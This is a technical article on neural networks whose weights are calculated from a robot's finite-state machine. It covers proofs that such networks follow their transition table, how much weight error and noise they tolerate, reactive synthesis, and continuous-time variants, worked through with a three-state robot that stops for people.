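# Neural robot controllers built from a state machine: what can be guaranteed and what cannot

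## What a neural controller built from a state machine is

A neural controller built from a state machine is an artificial neural network that runs a robot according to an explicit table of states and rules. A designer writes the table first and then calculates the network's connections so that the network follows it. For most neural networks in robotics, nobody writes a table, and an optimisation process adjusts the connections over many examples or trials until the robot performs well. Designed controllers are attractive because they are predictable. People who run a factory or hospital where a robot moves among others want to know beforehand what happens when someone steps in front of it.

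### Controllers, neurons and states

A controller is the part of a robot that turns sensor readings into motor commands. It does this repeatedly, in cycles that often last a fraction of a second. The robot moves, the surroundings change, and the next readings reflect both. Engineers call the controller, body, sensors and surroundings together the closed loop. The closed loop can go wrong even when the controller does exactly what its designer intended, for instance because the brakes are worn.

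An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight and adds up the results, and its output depends on the sum. In the simplest version, the output is 1 (the neuron "fires") if the sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (Kleene, 1951) gives the example of a neuron with three excitatory inputs, two inhibitory inputs and a threshold of three. It fires at one moment if and only if all three excitatory inputs fired at the moment before and neither inhibitory input did. So a single neuron can compute a logical statement of the form "J and K and L, but not M and not N", and a designer can choose the statement by setting the threshold and the connections.

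A network whose connections run only from input to output produces an output that depends only on the current input. A recurrent network feeds some of its own activity back as input, so earlier events can affect later outputs. A robot that must stay stopped after a person has walked past needs some memory of this kind, because its sensors may by then show an empty floor.

A finite-state machine is a way to describe such memory. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a finite set of input symbols. One rule gives the next state, δ(*q*, *a*), for every current state *q* and input symbol *a*, and another gives the output. In a Moore machine the output depends only on the state, while in a Mealy machine it also depends on the symbol.

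### A robot that stops for people

As an example, a mobile robot has three states (Idle, Work and Stop) and three input symbols ("go", "person" and "reset"). It starts in Idle. The table gives the next state for each combination of state and input symbol.

| Current state | Motor | Next state after "go" | Next state after "person" | Next state after "reset" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | off | Work | Stop | Idle |
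| Work | on | Work | Stop | Idle |
| Stop | off | Stop | Stop | Idle |

These nine cells specify the robot's entire behaviour at this level of description. The important one is the response to "go" in Stop, which leaves the state unchanged, so pressing the start button does not restart the robot after it has stopped for someone.

After "person", this robot's motor must stay off until a reset and then a go. The proof is short. "Person" leads to Stop from every state, and the motor is off there. Only "reset" leads out of Stop, and it leads to Idle, where the motor is still off. From Idle, only "go" leads to Work. If "person" occurs again between the reset and the go, the machine returns to Stop and needs another reset and go.

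It matters that the table has no empty cells. Gan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Help Developers with Robotic Finite State Machine Modification?*, define a state machine so that each state maps every one of its possible outcomes to a next state. Engineers' diagrams can be looser. Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026), in *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, note that state-machine notation does not require the conditions on outgoing arrows to be mutually exclusive, or a default for when none of them holds. The filled table avoids both problems, provided that exactly one symbol arrives at a time. If a person walks in just as somebody presses "go", an earlier step has to decide which symbol the machine receives.

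The requirement about the motor is a safety property, meaning that something bad must never happen. A liveness property requires that something wanted eventually happens. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while the room is busy (safety) and must at some point visit the break room (liveness). Controllers need both kinds of requirement, because a robot that never moves satisfies any safety property about its motor. For the three-state robot, "after stopping for a person, it eventually works again" is a liveness property. The table alone cannot guarantee it, because someone has to send the reset, and that might never happen.

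Model checking is an automatic search through all the reachable states of a model. It either proves a property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates the property. A model with three states can be checked by hand, and software can check models far too large for that.

### Trained weights and calculated weights

To turn the table into a network, a designer can give each state its own neuron and set the weights so that, for example, the neuron for Work fires at the next step when the neurons for Idle and "go" are firing now. The designer therefore knows what each neuron stands for before the network runs.

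In training, by contrast, the designer picks the network's size and a measure of success, such as closeness to recorded human driving or a reward for reaching a goal, and an optimisation process finds the weights. Bader and Hitzler write in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* that what the network has learned is then hidden in its structure and weights, where nobody can directly analyse or reuse it. In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues list other known weaknesses: trained controllers often do badly in situations unlike their training data, an adversary can mislead them with altered inputs, and they can collect a high reward without doing what the designer wanted (reward hacking). Despite these weaknesses, they credit training with most of the recent progress in robot manipulation and general-purpose robots. Designers have had little success in writing down the abilities involved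 as rules.

Bader and Hitzler note that a network of *n* binary threshold neurons can be in only 2^*n* different states, and that its next state depends on its present state and the input. Any such network is therefore a finite-state machine, whether or not anyone trained it. But 100 neurons already allow more than 10^30 states, and no one can read a table of that size. The designer of a network built from a state machine starts with a table that fits on a page and can try to prove that the network always follows it.

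### Three grounds for trusting a controller

A controller is correct by construction if the method that produced it guarantees that it meets its specification, the explicit statement of what it must do. If someone proves that a method of calculating weights always gives a network that follows its state machine's table, the proof covers every network made that way.

Proof after the fact works on a finished controller, however it was made. A model checker or another verification tool takes the controller, usually with a model of its surroundings, and tries to prove that every possible run satisfies the specification. Such a proof can also justify trusting a trained network.

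Most controllers have only passed tests, which is weaker than having a guarantee. Engineers run the robot in simulation or in the real world and look for failures. One systematic way to do this is falsification, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as a deliberate search for an input that makes the system violate its specification. Falsification is good at finding faults, but finding none does not guarantee that none exist.

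Correctness by construction also doesn't guarantee that the specification is good. Suppose the designer had mistakenly written Work in the cell for "go" in Stop. A perfect method would then produce a network that restarts the robot whenever somebody presses the button, even if a person is beside it. Showing that the network follows the table therefore doesn't show that the table satisfies the safety property. A safe robot needs both, as well as sensors that produce the symbol "person" when a person is there.

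### State machines in ordinary robot software

Most state machines in robots run as ordinary program code, without neurons. In *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications*, Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues (2022) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for robot projects up to the end of 2021 that used any of four popular libraries. After removing copies, tutorials and coursework, they had 620 projects with 2,507 state machines. The main rival notation, the behaviour tree, appeared in 169 projects with 658 models. Behaviour trees, which come from computer games, are trees of conditions and actions that the program re-evaluates from the top at short intervals. Their use was growing quickly at the time, and the navigation software of ROS 2, the current version of the most widely used robotics framework, had already switched to them. But in 2026 Filippone and colleagues still described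 state machines as the de facto standard for modelling robot behaviour.

Engineers like state machines because, as Gan and colleagues note, they have a clear structure, deterministic behaviour and explicit transitions, which also give a developer an obvious place to add a fail-safe. The drawbacks grow with size. Filippone and colleagues note that an event that can occur at any time needs an outgoing arrow from every state. The "person" event therefore takes up three cells in the small table and would take up thirty in a machine with thirty states. Nesting states inside larger ones reduces this clutter. Pausing a task and resuming it later also requires extra states and arrows. This may be why developers keep their machines small, with an average of nine states in the GitHub collection.

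Developers commonly draw a state machine and then write the code by hand, with no firm link between the two. Li, Miyazawa and colleagues (2017), in *From Formalised State Machines to Implementations of Robotic Controllers*, tried to provide that link with RoboChart, a state-machine notation in which every diagram has a mathematically defined meaning. Their tool generates C++ code from the diagram. Each machine becomes a class, its current state becomes a variable, and the actions on entering, occupying and leaving a state become functions. The program updates the state once per control cycle.

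The approach was tested on two tasks for swarms of small wheeled robots. In the first, the swarm should gather in a single cluster, and each robot has two states, depending on whether it sees another robot straight ahead. Twenty simulated robots formed a single cluster in all ten trials. In the second, a three-state controller should move the group towards a light, and it succeeded in all ten trials.

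In this example, trust in different aspects of the controller rests on different grounds. The code matches the diagram by construction to the extent that the generator is right, but Li and colleagues describe the generator's mapping without proving it correct. Because the diagram has a defined meaning, proof by model checking is possible. The only evidence for the clustering, which is the swarm's purpose, is the ten simulated runs, and Li and colleagues name the verification of such group behaviour as a future goal. The diagram also did not supply everything. The wheel speeds for the clustering task came from an earlier search over possible values, and for the light-seeking task the researchers left the operation that checks for light unspecified because it depends on the robot's sensors.

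Later work uses RoboChart for safety engineering. *Model Checking and Verification of Synchronisation Properties of Cobot Welding* (2024) applies it to a welding robot that works alongside people and has a controller made of five communicating state machines. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) uses it to produce evidence for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The RoboChart tool translates a model into the input languages of two model checkers, FDR and PRISM, and PRISM handles probabilities. Engineers can write the properties to check in a restricted form of English.

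### Where the idea comes from

Designing neural networks to a specification predates both robot software and the training methods that now dominate. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts treated nerve cells as all-or-none switches with fixed thresholds and fixed connections. They set out to calculate the behaviour of any given net, and to find a net that behaves in a specified way. For the second problem, they gave a workable procedure for "constructing nervous nets to order", limited to cases that do not refer to events indefinitely far in the past. The three-state robot falls outside that limit because its motor must stay off whether someone walked by a second ago or last week, which requires a network with loops.

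McCulloch and Pitts also treated nets with loops, but Kleene found that part of their paper obscure and worked the matter out independently in a 1951 memorandum for RAND, which became a book chapter in 1956. He considered input patterns built from fixed-length patterns by choosing between them, placing one after another, or repeating them. For each such pattern, he showed how to construct a net in which a particular neuron fires two time steps after the pattern is complete. He also proved that a finite automaton can recognise no other patterns. So threshold neurons can control any behaviour that a digital automaton can. Bader and Hitzler credit the equivalence of networks and state machines to the 1943 paper, though Kleene's complaint suggests that he deserves a good share of the credit for a proof others could follow. Yu's *Regular Languages* (1997) traces the formal study of finite automata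 back to McCulloch and Pitts's nets.

Kleene mentions designing "a robot to behave in a pre-assigned manner", on paper or in metal. He also calls it unrealistic to assume that living neurons or mechanical parts never misfire, and suggests running duplicate nets in parallel to keep the probability of failure small.

### The case for and the case against

A designer and an outside inspector can both read the state machine's table, and whatever they prove about it also holds for a network that follows it exactly. The network needs no training data, so it cannot pick up flaws from gaps or accidental patterns in such data. Because it is a neural network, it can also run on hardware made of artificial neurons, or connect to trained networks that handle tasks such as vision.

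One argument against this kind of controller is that someone has to think of every state and symbol beforehand. Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model can capture a robot's surroundings faithfully, and the number of states multiplies as the model takes in more detail. They also cite the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods which scale with data and computing power tend to outperform methods built on human knowledge. Another objection is that ordinary program code can run the same table without any neurons.

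## Proofs that a network follows its state machine exactly

A proof about the table applies to the robot only if the network follows the table for every input sequence and for as long as the robot runs. With threshold neurons, this takes a few lines to prove, and the three-state robot is small enough to work through in full.

### The three-state robot as a network

The construction uses one neuron for each cell of the table. In *Finite-state computation in analog neural networks*, Forcada and Carrasco (2001) credit Marvin Minsky with a general construction from threshold neurons that uses a number of neurons proportional to the number of states. Bader and Hitzler draw a small network for a machine with two states.

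The robot's network has an input unit for each symbol and a state unit for each state. Exactly one input unit and one state unit are active at any time (a one-hot code). The network also has nine AND units, one for each pair of a state and a symbol. Each AND unit receives a connection of weight 1 from each of its state and input units. Its threshold is 1.5, so it fires only when both are active. Its only outgoing connection, also of weight 1, goes to the state unit for the next state given by the table. Each state unit is an OR unit with a threshold of 0.5, so one active AND unit connected to it is enough to switch it on.

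| AND unit | Receives from | Sends to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Idle, "go" | Work |
| 2 | Idle, "person" | Stop |
| 3 | Idle, "reset" | Idle |
| 4 | Work, "go" | Work |
| 5 | Work, "person" | Stop |
| 6 | Work, "reset" | Idle |
| 7 | Stop, "go" | Stop |
| 8 | Stop, "person" | Stop |
| 9 | Stop, "reset" | Idle |

That makes 27 connections. The motor runs whenever the Work unit is active. In each control cycle, the AND units respond first, then the state units, whose new activity feeds back into the AND units in the next cycle.

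Suppose someone starts the robot, a person walks past, and the operator presses "go" again before remembering to reset:

| Cycle | Symbol | AND unit that fires | Active state unit afterwards | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "go" | 1 | Work | on |
| 2 | "person" | 5 | Stop | off |
| 3 | "go" | 7 | Stop | off |
| 4 | "reset" | 9 | Idle | off |
| 5 | "go" | 1 | Work | on |

A proof by induction shows that the network agrees with the machine on inputs of any length. At the start, the designer sets the Idle unit to 1 and the other two state units to 0, which matches the machine's starting state. Now suppose that the two agree after *t* symbols, so that only the unit for the machine's current state *q* is active, and let the next symbol be *a*. The AND unit for *q* and *a* receives 1 + 1 = 2 and fires. Every other AND unit has at most one active input, so it receives at most 1 and stays silent.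 The active AND unit switches on the state unit for δ(*q*, *a*), and the other state units receive 0, so the network and the machine still agree after *t* + 1 symbols. The argument does not depend on the number of states or symbols, so it covers every network built by the same recipe.

### Room for error in the weights

Weights on physical hardware are never exactly 1. Suppose each weight can be up to η above or below 1, while the thresholds are exact. An AND unit that should fire then receives at least 2 − 2η, which is guaranteed to reach its threshold of 1.5 only if η is at most 0.25. An AND unit with one active input receives at most 1 + η, which stays below 1.5 if η is less than 0.5. A state unit that should fire receives at least 1 − η, which again limits η to 0.5. The first condition is the strictest, so the proof holds for any error below 0.25 per weight.

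If the thresholds can also be off by η, the condition becomes 2 − 2η ≥ 1.5 + η, and the limit on η falls to one sixth. With exact thresholds, lowering the AND threshold from 1.5 to 4/3 raises the limit to one third.

Errors inside the margin don't build up, even if the weights drift from cycle to cycle, because each neuron still outputs exactly 0 or 1. If the errors exceed the margin, the network may follow a different transition table. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) constructs recurrent networks from state machines, then deliberately adds random noise to the weights to change the transitions, so that training has something to correct. Fine-tuning can also move the weights outside the margin, so anyone who fine-tunes a constructed network has to check the weights afterwards.

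The margin also covers noise in a running neuron if the noise has an upper limit, which Gaussian noise does not. Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, cite a result by Maass and Sontag that recurrent networks with Gaussian noise cannot recognise every pattern that a finite-state machine can. In a rough calculation for the robot, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs the sum in every neuron, independently in each cycle. Eight of the twelve AND and OR units are then five standard deviations from their thresholds, and each of these misfires with a probability of about 3 in 10 million per cycle. At ten cycles a second, some neuron misfires about once every twelve hours. Not every misfire is dangerous, but on hardware like this the proof can show only that the network follows its state machine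 with a certain probability. The designer may have to add redundancy, such as several copies of the network that vote on each motor command.

### How properties carry over from the machine

Engineers often write properties for model checking in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (G), "at the next step" (X) and "until" to ordinary logic. For the robot, the formula G(person → X ¬motor) means that whenever there is a person, the motor is off at the next step. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) defines such a formula as true or false of an infinite sequence in which each step lists the propositions that hold at that moment. Its truth depends only on this sequence, not on whether the system consists of neurons or program code.

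The induction proof shows that the network and the machine produce the same motor commands for every sequence of single symbols. Every formula about symbols and motor commands is therefore true of both or false of both, so an engineer can run the model checker on the three-state machine and apply the result to the network. Liveness properties, which state that something eventually happens, also carry over because the agreement never ends. They would not carry over if the agreement held only for the first thousand symbols.

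The formula measures time only in steps, though, and includes neither seconds nor metres. "Motor off at the next step" specifies only the command, not how long a cycle takes or how far the robot rolls before it stops.

One can also check a network this small directly, without the table. Its three state units have eight possible patterns of activity, and so do its three input units, which gives 64 combinations. Checking them all would reveal two problems that the proof does not address.

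### Two symbols at once, or none

Like the table, the proof assumes that exactly one symbol arrives in each cycle. In practice "go" and "person" can arrive together.

If this happens in Work, the AND units 4 and 5 both receive 2 and fire. Unit 4 switches on Work and unit 5 switches on Stop, so the network is in two states at once, and the motor runs because the Work unit is active. If the operator keeps the button down, both states persist and the robot keeps driving whether or not the person is still there. Starting from Idle is worse in a way, because a stationary robot starts moving just as someone steps in front of it.

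*Positive Neural Networks in Discrete Time Implement Monotone-Regular Behaviors* (Ameloot and Van den Bussche, 2015) studies networks in which any set of input neurons can be active together. It shows that if all weights are positive, switching on more inputs never switches an output off. If "go" alone keeps the motor on, then "go" and "person" together must keep it on too. Letting "person" override "go" requires inhibition, meaning a connection with a negative weight. The paper also notes that several earlier studies, including work by Carrasco and colleagues, used encodings that activate only one input neuron at a time.

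The opposite problem occurs when no symbol arrives. Each AND unit then receives at most 1, so none fires, and all three state units become inactive. The network can't recover its lost state, because even the AND units for "reset" need an active state unit. The motor is off, so the safety property holds, but the robot can't move again until someone restarts the controller. For most robots this would happen almost at once, because in most control cycles nobody presses or triggers anything.

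Four extra neurons between the raw inputs and the AND units solve both problems:

| Cleaned-up symbol | Weights from the raw inputs | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "person" | person +1 | 0.5 |
| "reset" | reset +1, person −1 | 0.5 |
| "go" | go +1, person −1, reset −1 | 0.5 |
| "none" | person −1, reset −1, go −1 | −0.5 |

For each of the eight combinations of raw inputs, exactly one of these neurons fires. "Person" takes priority over "reset", and "reset" over "go". The fourth neuron fires only if all three inputs are off, and it supplies a null symbol. This symbol adds a column to the table and three more AND units, which send each state back to itself. The induction proof then applies to every possible input, and the tolerated weight error is still 0.25.

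Both repairs affect safety, so they belong in the specification. If "reset" had priority over "person", an operator could reset the robot while someone stood in front of it, and one more press would start it moving. The null symbol is harder to get right. Keeping the current state is sensible when nothing has happened, but a person sensor with a cut cable also sends no signal, so a robot in Work would keep working even if someone stepped in front of it. A more cautious specification would require the sensor to report "clear" in every cycle and would treat a missing report as "person". If an unsafe choice is made only in the wiring, a model checker that examines the nine-cell table will correctly approve the table even though the robot is dangerous.

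### Computing the machine from its requirements

A designer can also use reactive synthesis. The designer writes only the requirements, as a temporal-logic formula, and a tool computes a state machine that satisfies them.

Křetínský and colleagues describe the task as a game. At each step the environment chooses which inputs to switch on, then the system chooses its outputs. The system wins if the resulting infinite sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the formula. Their tool, SemML, translates the formula into an automaton on which the game is played, looks for a strategy that always wins, and writes it as a Mealy machine. If no such strategy exists, the tool can return a winning strategy for the environment as a counterexample.

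The robot's environment can switch on any subset of "go", "person" and "reset", including none. A machine synthesised from a formula over these inputs therefore has a response to all eight combinations, including any the engineer didn't think of. This offers no protection if the formula has the form "if only one input is on at a time, then ...". Such a formula is true as soon as its condition fails, so the tool can choose any behaviour for "go" together with "person".

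Counterexamples can also reveal missing assumptions. Suppose the engineer requires that the motor stay off after "person" until a "reset" and a "go", and that the robot always eventually work again. No controller can guarantee both, because the environment may never send "reset". The engineer has to add an assumption about the operator, for instance that a "reset" followed by an undisturbed "go" always comes eventually. With that assumption, the three-state machine meets both requirements.

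In the worst case, the time synthesis needs grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but current tools solve most benchmark problems. On the 1,585 problems of the 2025 synthesis competition, with a limit of 30 minutes each, SemML 2.0 solved 1,391 when the task was to produce a Mealy machine. Strix and ltlsynt solved 1,314 and 1,204. However, 924 of the problems were easy enough for every tool to solve in under ten seconds. SemML uses a trained model to guess which part of the automaton to explore first. A bad guess slows synthesis but doesn't make the resulting machine wrong, so this is an attractive way to use learning in a safety-critical tool.

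The synthesised machine can be converted directly into a network. Each transition becomes an AND unit, which for a Mealy machine also connects to the output units. The machine satisfies the formula and the network follows the machine exactly, so the network satisfies the formula too. This guarantee still depends on the synthesis tool being free of bugs, and Křetínský and colleagues wrote their own model checker to test the machines it produces.

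### Neurons with smooth outputs

Most modern networks use neurons whose output rises smoothly with their input, because training by gradient descent needs this. A common choice is the logistic function *g*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. Every output is therefore slightly wrong, and feedback carries the error into the next cycle. Carrasco and colleagues write that trained networks often behave like a state machine on short inputs, but on longer ones the activity patterns that represent different states blur and finally merge.

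Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, addressed this with networks in which the weights act on products of a state neuron and an input neuron. The product does the job of the AND unit. Forcada and Carrasco set out a closely related version in which every weight is either *H* or −*H*, for a single number *H* that they call the weight parameter. When symbol *a* arrives, the new output of state neuron *i* is

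*g*(*H* × (sum of ±*x*ⱼ over all states *j*)),

where *x*ⱼ is the old output of neuron *j*. The sign is plus if the table sends state *j* to state *i* on symbol *a*, and minus otherwise.

Whether the network follows its state machine depends on the size of *H*. Suppose the network for the robot's table has *H* = 2, starts in a perfectly clean Stop state, and receives "go" repeatedly. The Stop neuron's output should stay near 1, but it falls to 0.88, 0.78 and 0.72 over the first three presses while the Work neuron's output rises. At the eighth press, Work is at 0.54 and Stop is at 0.46. The robot has restarted without a reset, although every weight has the right sign and the first seven presses would have looked fine in a test. With *H* = 3.2, the Stop neuron settles at about 0.94 and stays there however many times "go" is pressed.

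The proof that *H* = 3.2 is enough is again an induction. An output counts as high if it is at least 0.88 and low if it is at most 0.12, and the induction assumes that one state neuron is high and the other two are low. In the worst case, the neuron that should become high receives 3.2 × (0.88 − 0.12 − 0.12) ≈ 2.05, and its output is about 0.886. A neuron that should become low receives at most −2.05, which gives about 0.114. The new outputs stay within the same bands, so the same argument applies to every later symbol. The errors never vanish, but they stay bounded because the logistic function is almost flat where its output is close to 0 or 1. There it shrinks errors in each cycle by at least as much as the weights enlarge them.

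Forcada and Carrasco list the smallest values of *H* for which this worst-case argument works. They are 3.113 for three states, 4.863 for ten and 6.224 for thirty, so larger machines need only moderately larger weights. These values are conservative. Carrasco and colleagues generated small random machines and ran their networks on 200 random sequences of 2,000 symbols. If an output only had to be on the right side of 0.5, a little over half the theoretical *H* was enough on average. For machines with roughly 80 to 165 states, the average was between 56 and 75 percent, depending on the type of network. However, Omlin and Giles noted that random machines represent average cases, and showed by experiment that for some extreme machines the necessary weight strength does grow with the number of states. A designer of a safety controller should therefore use the theoretical value rather than one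 that merely passed tests.

Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020), in *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs*, extended this kind of proof to a state machine with a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. They proved that for any sufficiently small tolerance ε, *H* can be chosen so that, if the network starts in exact agreement with the ideal machine, every component of its state and stack stays within ε of the ideal value for all time.

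Their proof starts with a single step. If all components are within ε of their ideal values before the step, the sums that determine the next state are off by at most *C*ε, for some constant *C*. The ideal sums are 0 or 1, and the logistic function is nearly flat at both because its steep part lies halfway between them. If *C*ε is small enough and *H* large enough, the outputs are therefore within ε of their ideal values again, and by induction this holds after every step. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (Mali, Kifer and colleagues, 2023) restates a lemma that makes the central step precise: a sufficiently steep logistic function can reduce any error smaller than one half to any size the designer wants. Stogin and colleagues add that the weights only need to be close to their ideal values.

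A stack could store a robot's interrupted task while the robot deals with a person, whereas a plain state machine needs extra states for pausing and resuming. But the theorem only guarantees that a large enough *H* exists, without giving a number, so the tables for plain state machines are more useful to an engineer who has to choose weights.

Forcada and Carrasco also point out that all these encodings assume an external clock and a separate memory that holds the previous state until the next cycle, and that networks with continuous dynamics have to provide both themselves.

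### Networks that grow with the input

A more recent construction uses no feedback. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines*, proves that for any state machine and any input length *T*, there is a feedforward network that gives exactly the machine's answer on all inputs of that length. The network has one layer, or a small group of layers, for each symbol. Each computes the next state from the previous state and its symbol, and one more layer computes the final answer.

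The theorem is correct for each fixed input length, but a robot keeps receiving input for as long as it runs. At ten control cycles a second, an eight-hour shift has 288,000 steps. The network would need at least as many layers, and it could not process any input that came after the last one. Giving it only the most recent inputs doesn't help either, for the same reason that McCulloch and Pitts's nets without loops could not control this robot. Reusing one layer and feeding its output back in would remove the limit, but it would also make the network recurrent again. Dhayalkar's *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (2025) uses the same weights in every layer, so the number of weights no longer grows with the length of the input, but the depth still does.

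Dhayalkar's experiments test trained networks with the layered structure, rather than networks with calculated weights. One task was to decide whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, which requires only a two-state machine. Average accuracy was 100 percent for sequences of up to seven symbols, 99.75 percent for eight and 98.2 percent for ten. In another experiment, small networks learned single transitions with the states written as binary numbers, and they got 93 percent right for machines with 32 states. These errors don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. But they illustrate why calculated weights matter for the robot, where a single wrong cell in the table can restart the motor.

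### Why other recurrent networks are harder to verify

The designed network is easy to reason about because, with cleaned-up inputs, its three state units show only three of their eight possible patterns of activity, and the designer knows beforehand what each one means. With smooth neurons, the units can take infinitely many values, but these provably stay within three small regions.

Recurrent networks in general have no such limit. Mali and colleagues prove that if neurons can store numbers with unlimited precision, 11 of them are enough to simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt, so no algorithm can decide for every such network whether the neuron that drives the motor will ever fire. Actual networks have limited precision, so an algorithm can always answer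 the question in principle, but there are usually far too many states to check one by one. Verification tools therefore have to exploit some structure in the network, and a trained network may not have any.

Another approach is to extract a state machine from a network after training. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) tests this on thousands of networks trained to recognise simple patterns. One method builds the machine by querying the network about particular inputs. When training had stopped at 85 to 90 percent accuracy, this method sometimes produced machines with more than 100 states, including for a pattern that needs only three. Methods that group similar network activity came much closer to the right number. Even a neat extracted machine may not match the network's computation, an objection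 that Forcada and Carrasco also report. A proof about the extracted machine applies to the network only if there is also a proof that the two are equivalent.

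## Theory and chip tests of networks that hold states in continuous activity

If a network provably does what the table does, a programmer can leave out the neurons, store the table in memory and look up one cell per control cycle. For the three-state robot, this takes nine entries and a few lines of code, which an inspector can read without thinking about weights or thresholds. On an ordinary processor, simulating the neurons only adds computation and the risk of wiring mistakes.

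There are replies, but they only apply to some robots. One concerns neuromorphic chips, which have circuits that imitate neurons and may use very little power. Some of these chips contain analogue parts that vary too much from one to the next for conventional digital logic, so a controller for such a chip has to consist of neurons and tolerate errors. Another reply is that sensors deliver continuous signals, which a network with continuous activity might take in directly, without a separate step that turns a distance reading into "person". Movement is continuous too, so a single network might both choose an action and produce the motor signals.

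These networks all hold a state as an attractor, a pattern of activity to which they return after a small disturbance, rather than as the exact zeros and ones of the threshold construction. How much of the guarantee remains depends on how large a disturbance the network can recover from.

### A state machine inside a differential equation

In a continuous-time recurrent neural network there are no control cycles. Each cell *i* has a level *y*ᵢ that changes smoothly:

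d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = −*y*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ φ(*y*ⱼ) + *I*ᵢ(*t*)

The first term pulls the level back towards zero. The sum adds the weighted outputs φ(*y*ⱼ) of all the cells, and *I*ᵢ(*t*) is an external input, such as a sensor signal. A cell's output is close to 0 when its level is well below 0.5, rises steeply around 0.5, and is close to 1 when its level is well above 0.5.

Researchers in evolutionary robotics often use these networks and let a search process find the weights. Ashwin and Postlethwaite (2020), in *Excitable Networks for Finite State Computation with Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculate them from a directed graph, which has a dot for each state and an arrow for each permitted transition. Each state has its own cell. When the network is in a state, that state's cell is active, with a level of about 1. Every other cell rests at a level that depends only on how the arrows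 connect it to the active cell:

| Cell | Weight from the active cell | Resting level (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The active cell itself | 1 | 1 |
| Leading: an arrow runs from the active state to this one | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Trailing: an arrow runs from this state to the active one | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| No arrow in either direction | 0 | 0 |

To move the network from state A to state B, an input has to raise B's level. Suppose it raises B from 0.3 to 0.7. B's output is now almost 1, so B's connection to itself keeps its level high, and its connection to A, with a weight of −0.7, lowers A's level. A now receives 1 from itself and about −0.7 from B, so its level falls towards 0.3. When it passes 0.5, A's output switches off, and its level falls further to −0.7 while B's settles at 1. Ashwin and Postlethwaite call this an excitable connection of amplitude δ, meaning that some push smaller than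 δ takes the network from A's resting pattern to B's.

The designer sets the input threshold by choosing δ. The weight to leading cells is then 0.5 − δ/2, the weight to trailing cells is −0.5 − δ/2, and the output curve has a width parameter ε = δ/8. A δ of 0.4 gives the weights in the table. A smaller δ makes the network respond to weaker inputs, and the theorem allows δ to be as small as the designer likes.

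The three-state robot doesn't fit this construction as it stands. The theorem excludes pairs of states with arrows in both directions, such as Idle and Work, because each cell would have to be leading and trailing at once. It also excludes triangles, such as the one where Idle leads to Work and Stop, and Work leads to Stop. After "go", the cells for Idle and Work are both briefly active, so the Stop cell receives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and can switch on even though nobody is there. A designer could avoid both problems by adding a state in the middle of each of the robot's five arrows, which takes eight cells instead of three. Arrows from a state to itself aren't allowed either, but the network doesn't need them because it stays in its state when nothing happens.

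### When the network moves without being asked

For the smooth output curve in their simulations (ε = 0.05), Ashwin and Postlethwaite calculate that a leading cell switches on by itself if its weight from the active cell exceeds about 0.303. A steady input adds to that weight's contribution, so the limit applies to their sum. A leading cell already receives 0.3, so a steady input of about 0.003 is enough to switch it on, while a cell with no arrow from the active state needs about 0.303.

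The network accepts a continuous sensor signal, but somebody has to scale it until every real "go" falls within the right range. In Stop, the "go" signal has to stay below 0.303, or it will switch on a cell that the table doesn't permit and restart the robot. In Idle, the same signal has to exceed 0.003, while sensor drift must not. This scaling is effectively a sensor-to-symbol mapping. One line of code that compares the reading with a limit does the same job and is easier to inspect.

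Small errors in the weights can also make the network leave a state. With a leading weight of 0.305 instead of 0.3, the resting patterns disappear, and a network with three states in a ring cycles through them forever without any input. An error of 1 percent in the weights is enough to cross the limit at which the patterns disappear, whereas the threshold network tolerates 25 percent. Tests may miss this fault because, just beyond the limit, the network stays near each old resting pattern for a while before moving on, and this delay grows without bound as the weight approaches the limit.

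Random noise has a similar effect. At a leading weight of 0.3 and a noise level of σ = 0.05, the simulated network moved round the same ring with no other input. A lower weight makes it steadier. For a weight of 0.2 and the same noise, a rough calculation with the standard formula for escape over a barrier gives an average of 1.2 million time constants before the first unrequested transition, or a little over three hours if a cell's time constant is 10 milliseconds. With noise a fifth weaker, the average is more than five months. At the lower weight, however, a steady input has to exceed 0.1 rather than 0.003 before the network responds.

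The theorem guarantees that every arrow in the graph exists as a transition, but a safety property such as "the motor stays off after Stop" depends on there being no other transitions. Ashwin and Postlethwaite prove that there are none only for pushes that change the levels of the active cell and one other cell. They conjecture that, with suitable weights, almost every small push leads either back to the same state or along an arrow. The proof also assumes an output curve made of straight segments. For the smooth curve, there are only simulations and analyses of small examples.

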